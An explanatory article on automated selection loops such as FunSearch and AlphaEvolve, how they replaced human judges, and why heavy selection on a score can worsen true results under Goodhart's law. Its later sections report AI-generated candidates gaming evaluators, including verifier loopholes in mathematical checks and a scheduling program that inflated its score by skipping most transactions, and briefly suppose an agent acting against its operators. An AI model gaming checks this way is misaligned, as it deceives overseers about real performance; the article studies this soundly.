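# Automated fitness functions and human oversight of AI

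## What is an automated fitness function, and why did it replace human judges?

An automated fitness function is a scoring rule that a computer applies, with no person judging each case, to decide which of many generated versions to keep and build on. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that imitates Darwinian evolution by repeatedly generating variants, keeping the better ones and varying those. Engineers have used it for decades on problems such as scheduling and design. More recently, researchers have paired it with large language models, which write the variants, so these loops can now produce programs, prompts, texts and other AI agents. People set up the loops but look at very few of the versions they generate. There is disagreement about whether human oversight (people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop a process) is still possible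 under this arrangement, and about whether losing it could end in catastrophe.

A candidate is one of the generated items that a selection loop chooses between. The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate a score, and the evaluator is whatever computes that score, which may be a proof checker, a set of tests, a trained model or a person. The true goal is what the people who set up the loop want, and the score may track it closely or loosely.

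### Evolving a rule for packing boxes

Suppose a warehouse packs items into boxes that each hold 150 units. Items of sizes between 20 and 100 arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each before seeing the next, using as few boxes as possible. Computer scientists call this online bin packing. The two most common rules for it are first fit, which puts each item into the first box with room, and best fit, which puts it into the fullest box with room.

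Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tried to evolve a better rule with FunSearch, Google DeepMind's forerunner to AlphaEvolve. Each candidate is a short program that takes the size of the incoming item and the space left in every box, and gives each box a priority. The item goes into the box with the highest priority. The search starts from the best-fit rule.

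Variation comes from a language model. FunSearch puts two existing rules into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and the model writes a third. Inheritance happens in the same step, since the model works from the text of the two parents and can reuse parts of it. Selection relies on the fitness function, an "evaluate" function that the user wrote beforehand. It runs the new rule on sample packing problems and turns the number of boxes used into a score. FunSearch discards rules that crash, run out of time or give invalid output. It stores the rest in an archive of earlier candidates and draws the next parents from there, picking high scorers more often than low ones.

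When an item of size 50 arrives and the open boxes have 58 and 90 units left, best fit puts it in the first box. This leaves a gap of 8, which no later item can fill because the smallest item is 20. One of the evolved rules puts the item in the second box instead and leaves 40 units, which a later item may use. If the first box had 54 units left, the evolved rule would put the item there, since a gap of 4 wastes little. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analyzed this rule in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* and found that it never leaves a gap of between 7 and 21 units.

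Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that, on the largest of four standard problem sets, the evolved rule used 2.47% more boxes than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% more for best fit. Apart from the starting rule and the fixed program around it, users conveyed what they wanted only through the box count. No one had to know in advance that medium-sized gaps were the problem.

### When people did the selecting

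In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins published *The Blind Watchmaker* and an accompanying program in which a person, rather than an automated fitness function, chose which drawings reproduced. As Dawkins recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, nine numerical genes controlled the shape of a branching line drawing, which he called a biomorph. The screen showed a parent surrounded by its offspring, each slightly different because the program had added a small amount to a gene or subtracted it. The user clicked on one offspring, which moved to the centre and produced the next brood. After enough generations the drawings looked like insects and flowers.

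Bullock (2006) observes in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* that people ordinarily think of artistic work as both making and choosing. In Dawkins's program, the person only chose among the things the computer made.

This grew into a research field called interactive evolutionary computation. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) reviewed about 250 papers on uses from computer graphics to the fitting of hearing aids. The approach was attractive because people can often recognise what they want without being able to specify it. In one project, users bred the lighting for a computer-generated figure. Most people can tell good lighting from bad but don't know where to put the lamps. The method helped designers with little or no experience but gave experienced designers no significant advantage.

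Almost everyone in this field reports that fatigue limits human judges. According to Takagi, a user can usually manage 10 or 20 generations at most, and each generation can have only as many candidates as the screen or the user's memory allows. Twenty generations of twenty pictures require 400 judgements, which take a little over an hour at ten seconds each. At that pace, 10,000 candidates would take about 28 hours. FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples for its results, which would take some 2,800 hours, or about 70 forty-hour working weeks. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for a whole FunSearch run on rented computers. A human judge would cost more at any plausible wage, even if a person could assess a packing rule in ten seconds by looking at it, which is doubtful.

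People's preferences also drift, and so do their ratings of the same picture. This looks like the smaller problem, since Takagi cites simulations, based on measured human fluctuations, in which the drift had little effect on the search. Some drift may even be useful. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) treats the user's changing criteria as a source of lucky discoveries. Johnson (2016), in *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music*, notes that a person can reward a surprise that nobody would have thought to ask for, which a fixed formula cannot do.

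Researchers tried several ways to reduce the user's work. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) describes one, which lets people continue from promising designs that other users have already bred. Another trains a model of the designer's taste to score candidates between the designer's own choices. According to *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), the designer then loses immediate control, and the model may fit the latest choices too closely or too loosely. In *Road to Human as the Fitness Function*, Font, Arcega and colleagues instead kept a person as the evaluator for a software engineering task, arguing that people understand context better, and worked on reducing the number of candidates that person had to evaluate.

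The word "replaced" fits only some tasks. Automated evolution is older than the biomorphs. The timeline in Simons (2015), *Evolving Software*, lists Alex Fraser's computer simulation of natural evolution under 1957, after an earlier hint at the idea by Alan Turing. When someone could express the goal as a number, a computer did the scoring from the start. People scored the results when nobody could do that, mainly in matters of taste, and trained models have been taking over this work.

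### Five kinds of evaluator

Automated evaluators differ in how directly they measure the true goal. From most to least direct, they are exact checkers, test suites and benchmarks, simulators, learned judges, and audience metrics.

An exact checker determines whether a candidate meets a formal definition. FunSearch used one to search for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid, with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. A program can check every triple and count the points, so a high score guarantees a large cap set, and nobody has to trust the language model. In four of 140 attempts, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

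Test suites and benchmarks check a candidate on a sample of cases, and the packing rules show what a sample can miss. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also evolved a rule on problems whose item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which is common in real scheduling work. With 100,000 items, the rule came within 0.03% of the theoretical minimum, while best fit was 3.79% above it. Sim and colleagues then tested five evolved rules and five hand-made ones on 6,064 problems from twelve datasets. Best fit came first overall. The rule evolved on Weibull problems came last on every dataset, including one with Weibull sizes generated from different parameters. The original score was not wrong, and a firm whose items follow the training distribution might be happy with a specialist rule. But the score was too narrow a measure if the goal was a good packing rule in general.

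With a simulator, the cases themselves are artificial. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention earlier projects in which a language model wrote code for two-dimensional virtual robots, and the score was how far each robot travelled over simulated terrain. If the goal is a real robot that walks, the score's usefulness depends on how well the simulated ground and joints match real ones.

A learned judge is a model trained to predict how people would judge a candidate. Johnson describes work by Hornby and Bongard, who trained a group of neural networks on one user's preferences and used the networks' predictions in place of the user's judgements once the predictions were confident enough. Large language models that grade candidates are a newer kind of learned judge. A learned judge's score is an estimate of human judgement, and it may be inaccurate for candidates unlike those in the training data.

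Audience metrics score candidates by the reactions of many people. An exhibition might score an evolving picture by how long visitors stand in front of it, and Biles and Eign, another of Johnson's examples, took ratings for evolved music from an audience. People take part in this process, but none of them has to consider whether a candidate should be kept. Visitors may stand in front of a picture because they admire it, because it puzzles them, or because the room is crowded.

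The order depends on the goal. If someone only wants attention, viewing time measures success almost exactly. When users breed pictures to suit their own taste, no check is more direct than their own judgment.

### Selection and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also uses a score to improve what an AI system produces, but it changes the model itself. The model produces an output, the evaluator scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and the average score rises. FunSearch instead uses selection. It keeps the language model's weights fixed and searches for individual programs with high scores, which improves the programs in its archive.

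Some systems do both. *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes Eureka, which uses a language model to write reward functions, the scoring rules for reinforcement learning, for simulated robots. Each robot learns from one of these rules, the simulation records quantities such as how long the robot stays upright, and the best rules go back into the prompt for another round. On most tasks, the resulting reward functions outperform those written by experts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that other projects fine-tune a model on its own outputs after an evaluator has removed the incorrect ones, so the selection also changes the model's weights.

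Either way, the procedure optimizes only R(x). If the evaluator scores something highly that the user does not want, selection will fill the archive with it, and reinforcement learning will make the model more likely to produce it. A user can delete a bad program from an archive, but a tendency trained into the weights can affect whatever the model does next.

### What people still decide

Someone breeding biomorphs looks at the candidates, applies a criterion and keeps the process going with a single click. An automated loop separates these acts and makes most of them optional for a person.

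Someone has to write the criterion. Font and colleagues observe that engineers can reuse their encoding of candidates and the operations that vary them on new problems with small changes, but that the fitness function must include a lot of knowledge about the particular field. Writing it also involves choosing sample cases, which for the packing rule with the 150-unit boxes were twenty problems of 120 items each.

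A check of the criterion is easier to leave out because the loop runs just as well without it. Sim and colleagues did their check from outside, thirteen months after the FunSearch paper appeared.

Inspecting candidates can improve results. While reading a program that FunSearch had evolved for a problem related to cap sets, the researchers noticed a symmetry, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got a better mathematical bound than the unrestricted search had. But readable code can still be hard to understand. Herrmann and Pallez, who are specialists, could follow the Weibull rule only up to a line that subtracts the previous box's score from each box's score, and had to run experiments to find out what the rule did from there on. They eventually replaced the evolved rules with a simpler two-parameter rule that performed better.

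Deciding whether to use a rule is separate from accepting its score. The rule for 150-unit boxes uses about 2% fewer boxes than best fit when there are 500 items to pack, but Herrmann and Pallez found that it does worse than best fit with fewer than 90 items. A manager with small orders should reject it, however well it scored.

Dawkins's program stopped whenever the user did, and in the interactive design tools that Simons presents, the designer decides when to end the search. An automated loop runs until it reaches a preset limit or someone intervenes, and a person can only intervene if they are watching.

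## How does an automated selection loop work, and what has it produced?

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, the 2023 system that produced the packing rules described above. Both run the same kind of loop, but FunSearch rewrote a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system also uses stronger language models, gives them more information, and needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions.

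### One generation, step by step

The user supplies a seed program and an evaluator. The seed program has to run, but it can be crude. The user marks which parts of it AlphaEvolve may change. The evaluator returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains a neural network to recognise what is in a picture. The user marks the network's design and training settings as open to change. The evaluator returns the network's accuracy and a second measure of how good its predictions are.

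AlphaEvolve begins a generation by drawing a parent program from the archive, along with other earlier programs for inspiration. In the example, the parent has an accuracy of 86.2% and an average score of 0.624. The inspiration program has a simpler network, with an accuracy of 79.6% and an average score of 0.513. AlphaEvolve prompts a language model with both programs and their scores to suggest an improvement to the parent. Users can add other material to the prompt, such as equations, research papers or advice. A language model can also write some of the instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate archive.

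The language model outputs a short diagnosis and a set of edits. In the example, the diagnosis is that the network is too small, and that a larger one will need some protection against memorising its training pictures. Each edit specifies lines in the parent and their replacements. One edit increases the network from three building blocks to six, and another swaps the training algorithm for a variant that keeps the network's weights small. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to produce a new candidate.

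The evaluator then runs the new program. If the average is 0.65, the program goes into the archive with that score. AlphaEvolve draws parents mainly from the better-scoring programs, so this one will probably have offspring, though its chances would be worse with a score of 0.60. The score depends only on how the program performs, not on how sensible the language model's diagnosis sounded.

Many of these steps run at the same time. Novikov and colleagues used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many candidates and a slower, more capable one for occasional better suggestions. Scoring a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so users can arrange the tests from easiest to hardest. A candidate that does badly on an easy test never reaches the harder ones. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as the simplicity of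 the code.

### Keeping the archive varied

If AlphaEvolve always edited its best program, the archive would soon hold mostly close relatives of that program. The search would stall once no small edit improved it, even if a very different design could do much better. Novikov and colleagues therefore took ideas for the archive from two older methods, MAP-Elites and island models.

MAP-Elites sorts candidates by some trait other than their score and keeps the best candidate of each type. If it sorted networks by size, it would keep the best small network even when every large one scored higher, because a later edit might make the small one more useful. An island model divides the candidates into groups that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange members, so one successful design cannot take over all the groups at once.

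Novikov and colleagues found that scoring candidates on several measures often improved the results, even when they cared about only one. They suspect that programs which excel on different measures also have different structures, and that the language model generates more varied ideas when given them.

### Matrices, data centres and training kernels

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

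The candidates in this project were programs that search for multiplication methods. A language model is slow and expensive compared with ordinary computation, so it makes sense to have it write a search program that can try many possibilities on its own. The seed was a standard numerical search. The evaluator ran each candidate from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the entries of each method to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact, not approximate.

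Novikov and colleagues note that other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods do not work recursively, meaning that they cannot be applied to blocks of a larger matrix as Strassen's can. The savings add up with recursion, because a 1,024×1,024 matrix divides into a 4×4 grid of blocks five times over, and using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level reduces the total by about 10%. An earlier AI system had found a recursive method with 47 multiplications, but only for an arithmetic in which 0 and 1 are the only numbers. The new claim is that 48 are enough for a recursive method in ordinary complex arithmetic. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, of the 54 combinations of matrix sizes tried, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method on 38 and improved on it for 14.

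Google's data centres have a version of the warehouse problem in which each item has two sizes. Every computing job needs some processor capacity and some memory, and a machine that runs out of memory cannot take more jobs even if its processors are idle. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives each machine the priority

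−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest priority. The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule avoids lopsided fits. Take a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free gets −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free gets −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8, although it has more room, because the job would use up half of its cores and hardly any of its memory.

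The baseline was the rule Google already used. AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads, and engineers then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After they introduced it across all of Google's data centres, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise have been wasted. This is better evidence than a simulator score because it was measured on real machines.

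The third result concerns a kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on a specialised chip. This one multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the size. The evaluator timed the kernel on real chips using half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected, and the engineers kept the other half for a final test. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the evolved rule than with the one Google's experts had designed. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which is a large saving at Google's scale.

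In both projects, the engineers had limited the damage a bad candidate could do. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that another part of the system has already found able to run the job. The tiling rule decides how to divide the work and does not change the arithmetic, so a poor choice slows the kernel without making its answers wrong.

AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the standard design software used later in the process caught the same improvement independently, so AlphaEvolve's change didn't add much.

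### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of which mathematicians had already solved. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer to most of them and improved on it in several cases. The paper also includes the problems on which it fell short. The trial was not independent of AlphaEvolve's makers. One of the four authors, Adam Zsolt Wagner, also co-wrote the AlphaEvolve paper, and two others, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, had suggested most of the open problems on which that paper reported new results.

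Preparing a problem took the authors up to a few hours on average, and they expect an equivalent traditional set-up would usually take much longer. On one fairly simple problem, the most economical way to beat the published record was to run the cheapest language model many times, which cost a few dollars. That model could not find the most elaborate constructions for a harder problem.

The authors write that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. One of their experiments involved Nikodym sets, which are sets of points on a finite *q* × *q* grid. For every point on the grid, such a set must contain a whole line through that point, except perhaps the point itself, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to *q* log *q*. The authors then mentioned in the prompt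 that it was possible to leave out about *q*^(3/2), which is far more when *q* is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually matched the known result.

The evaluator, which Georgiev and colleagues call the verifier, mattered just as much. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that as many as possible touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the more obvious count of touching cylinders, presumably because it rewards moving them closer even before they touch.

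They also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve gained points by exploiting loopholes in the set-up without finding a real solution. Some of their verifiers accepted invalid solutions. A condition such as "this function is never negative" applies to infinitely many points, but a program can check only some of them, so a function that is negative only between those points will pass. An automated check can therefore be weaker than the definition it stands for, even in mathematics, and they conclude that evaluators need careful design.

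Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at making discoveries that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to make, and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a new idea. They add that further work has already improved on some of the results announced with AlphaEvolve in May 2025.

### Release to Google's customers

Google offered AlphaEvolve to a limited group of cloud customers in December 2025 and made it generally available on July 9, 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that the evaluator runs on the customer's computers and only the scores go back to Google.

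Their announcement includes results from about twenty organisations. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. The warehouse operator FM Logistic shortened its picking routes by 10.4% compared with a method it had already heavily optimized. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published two months earlier, lists other uses. In one, a neural network that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid went from finding workable solutions 14% of the time to more than 88% of the time.

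These numbers deserve some caution. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that they all come from Google or its customers and that the announcement contains no independent benchmarks. Google also has little reason to publish the experiences of customers who gained nothing. A large improvement may also mean that the old program was poor. One laboratory reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a model of mortality from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but this is hard to believe because the Gemini models that write the candidates may well have been trained on it.

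### How much of the gain comes from evolution?

A simpler way to use the same language model and evaluator is independent sampling, which means giving the model the same prompt thousands of times, scoring every answer and keeping the best. This involves selection but no inheritance, since no candidate builds on an earlier one. If it works as well as evolution, AlphaEvolve's results are due mostly to the language model, the evaluator and the people who set up the problem.

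Novikov and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the language model the same seed program every time. The full system did clearly better with the same amount of computing on both matrix multiplication and a geometry problem. But they tested only these two tasks, with three runs each, and were evaluating their own system.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made a broader comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They could not run AlphaEvolve, which is not open source, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system from Sakana AI, the company where Risi works. They compared it with independent sampling and with a method they call sequential conditioned sampling, in which the prompt includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. Candidates can therefore inherit from earlier ones, but scores affect only the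 final choice.

Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve were each given a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and a problem description with very few hints. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably at a lower cost. But AlphaEvolve was far ahead on one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions. Its answer was 593, compared with 438 for both sampling methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve.

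Gideoni and colleagues found that changing the problem helped more than changing the search. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible upper limit on a certain constant. AlphaEvolve had lowered the limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the comparison got the same result. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also had a big effect. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three attempts when the prompt was full of such advice, and in one of three attempts without it.

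One weakness of this study is that the researchers had the budget for only one run of ShinkaEvolve on each mathematical problem. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. The IBM researchers ran three evolutionary systems forty times each on five tasks. On one task, which involved planning data transfers, the system with the worst average result came out best when the researchers compared each system's best run.

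The same group compared these three systems with independent sampling on the same five tasks. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually make this comparison unfairly by allowing both methods the same number of candidates. Language models process text in small units called tokens, and providers charge by the token. An evolutionary prompt must include the current program and part of the archive, so each evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens as an independent one.

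With equal numbers of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and one of those wins was indistinguishable from a tie. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. The goal of that problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The researchers think that editing a good program keeps producing improvements on this problem, while on the other four tasks a fresh attempt is nearly as good and much cheaper. Before making the comparison, they had to remove some invalid winning programs, including a scheduling program that scored five times the baseline by handling only 3 of its 300 transactions.

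Those figures come from runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When the group repeated the three engineering tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's lead averaged 30%. On the data-transfer task, its lead was more than 50%, compared with almost none with GPT-5 mini. The leads with GPT-5 mini may also be too low, because the comparison ended when independent sampling had nearly stopped improving but the evolutionary runs were still getting better.

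*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) also supports evolution. The task was to write control programs for mobile networks, and each method could produce 64 candidates per run. The evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after its first attempts. Giving each method the same number of candidates probably favoured evolution here too, but a larger budget may not have helped prompting much, since it had almost stopped improving.

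Evolution adds a lot on some tasks and very little on others, and the amount also depends on the language model. This matters to anyone paying for the computing, but it matters less for human oversight, because a program would still choose among thousands of candidates if independent sampling replaced evolution.

### What people did in these projects

People chose the problems and decided how to present them. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results after adding their own ideas to the seed program.

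People also wrote the evaluators. The online retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its demand forecasts. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that the company needed accurate forecasts for both the next 7 days and the full 28, and especially wanted to avoid forecasts that were too low, which would leave it short of stock. Its evaluator therefore combined the two periods and penalised low forecasts heavily. A programmer quoted by InfoQ complains that language models get the attention in this field even though the results depend mostly on well-designed set-ups of this kind.

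People also read the winning code. Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning for its scheduling problem partly because it would produce a short formula that engineers can understand and debug, rather than a neural network. In another project, AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code used to run language models by 32%. The loop had checked each candidate only on random inputs, so human experts reviewed the final version and confirmed it was correct for all inputs. An engineering director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, describes a similar arrangement: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

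One engineer would have needed 25 working weeks to read Klarna's 6,000 candidates at ten minutes each, but the search lasted only three weeks. Even the winning programs can be hard to understand. Georgiev and colleagues say that the search programs AlphaEvolve evolved for them are not easy to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the objects these programs find.

Some of the checking is also becoming automatic. For one family of problems, AlphaEvolve produced so many promising constructions that verifying them by hand would have been tedious. The mathematicians had another AI system, Deep Think, write proofs about them, and in one instance they used a third, AlphaProof, to turn a proof into a form that a computer can verify completely. The proofs for the four-dimensional constructions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

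## Why can more selection on a score make the real result worse?

Selection pressure is how strongly a loop favours high scores. Keeping the best of 10,000 candidates applies more pressure than keeping the best of ten, and the winner will usually have a higher score. Its true value, meaning how well it serves the true goal, may rise more slowly than the score, or fall. Which happens depends on the errors in the score.

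### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law from a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen and mentions evolutionary selection as an important source of the pressure.

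The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose a loop times candidate programs on a real chip, and the times vary slightly between runs. The program with the best time is probably fast, but it probably also had a lucky run, so it will tend to be slower next time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant, selection reaches candidates so unusual that the score no longer tracks the goal as it did for ordinary candidates. An example is a function that passes one of AlphaEvolve's mathematical checks because it violates the required condition only between the tested points.

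The causal variant requires someone to intervene in the system. For example, the better programs in an archive may usually be longer because they deal with more special cases. If an engineer notices this and tells the language model to write longer programs, the programs can get longer without getting better, and length is then no longer a fair sign of quality.

The adversarial variant involves someone else with different goals. If audience ratings decide which evolved tunes reproduce, fans of one style can organise to rate tunes in that style highly. A candidate that is a capable AI agent could also act against the people running the loop.

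### When the error is only noise

The regressional variant is simple to calculate. Let a candidate's score be *V* + *E*, where *V* is its true value and *E* is an error independent of *V*. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0. *V* has variance 1 and *E* has variance σ², so the score has variance 1 + σ².

True value accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the score's variance. If the distributions are normal, the same fraction of any given score is true value on average, so a candidate with score *s* has an expected true value of *s*/(1 + σ²).

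Now let *z*(*n*) be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and variance 1. The best score among *n* candidates is then *z*(*n*)√(1 + σ²) on average, and the winner's expected true value is

*z*(*n*)√(1 + σ²) ÷ (1 + σ²) = *z*(*n*)/√(1 + σ²).

*z*(*n*) is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. It never exceeds √(2 ln *n*) and gets close to that bound when *n* is large (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026). So it keeps growing, but each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before.

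If σ = 1, the best of 10 candidates has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. The best of 10,000 has an expected score of 5.45 and an expected true value of 2.72. With more candidates, the score overstates the winner's true value by more, but that value still rises and the top scorer is still the best choice. Someone who knows σ can also correct the score, in this case by halving it. This is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat.

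### Adding a rare flaw

More selection can make the real result worse if a few bad candidates get very high scores. In this made-up example, σ is still 1, but one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it a score of 10 although its true value is −2. An ordinary candidate almost never scores 10, so a flawed candidate wins whenever the pool contains one.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value without the flaw |
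|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.25 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.16 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.01 | −0.42 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.00 | −2.00 | 2.72 |

With 1,000 candidates, for example, the chance that none has the flaw is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%. The winner's expected true value is therefore 0.368 × 2.29 − 0.632 × 2 = −0.42.

The best number of candidates is around 70. With about 750, the winner is no better on average than a candidate picked at random. Someone who watches only the score will see nothing wrong, because the score keeps rising as candidates are added and rises fastest when the true value is falling sharply.

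The usual ways of checking an evaluator would probably miss this flaw. It lowers the correlation between score and true value only from 0.71 to 0.67. If a person inspected 100 candidates at random, there would be a 90% chance that none of them were affected by it. Inspecting the highest-scoring candidate out of 10,000 would reveal the flaw, provided the person can recognise a bad candidate.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure too much is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Pure noise of the kind described above produces neither form, because more selection still helps, but the rare flaw produces the strong form.

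### Inheritance makes a flaw spread

In the table, every candidate is an independent attempt. A selection loop also copies its winners, so a flaw that appears once can multiply.

Suppose a loop has 10,000 candidates, and those in the top tenth leave ten offspring each. Ten candidates (0.1%) have the flaw. They always rank at the top, and their offspring inherit the flaw, so there are 100 flawed candidates in the next generation and 1,000 in the one after. Those 1,000 fill the entire top tenth, so after three generations 100% of the candidates have the flaw.

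In real loops, changes to a program may remove a flaw, and dividing the archive into islands slows its spread. But selection can still spread a flaw widely. Oved and colleagues report that this happened in the search that produced the transaction-scheduling program that skipped 297 of its 300 transactions. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used this shortcut, and more than a third of all candidates had the same inflated score.

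### Measuring the decline with a stand-in judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which score answers. Developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use them to train chatbots or to pick the best of several answers.

Finding out when selection starts to do harm would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true value, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained other reward models on those labels. They then used these other models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to do the selecting.

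The gold score first rose and then fell as selection continued. To describe the curve, the researchers used KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. When a reward model picks the best of *n* answers, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly with *n*. If *d* is its square root, the gold score for best-of-*n* selection is approximately

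*d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it is approximately

*d*(α − β ln *d*).

In the best-of-*n* formula, α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit declines. The real score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

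Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the original model to produce the same gain or harm. But for a given score from the smaller judge, the two methods produced fairly similar gold scores.

With larger reward models, β was smaller, so the gold score peaked higher and after more selection. Using a larger language model to write the answers made less difference. The gold score started higher and gained less from selection, but it began to fall at almost the same point.

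Gao and colleagues also point out that the simple noise calculated above cannot explain the decline, since with that noise alone the gold score would keep rising forever. They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant, in which selection reaches outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a reward model may learn that they are always better.

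These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, which are now very old. The gold judge was also a model, so the results don't measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

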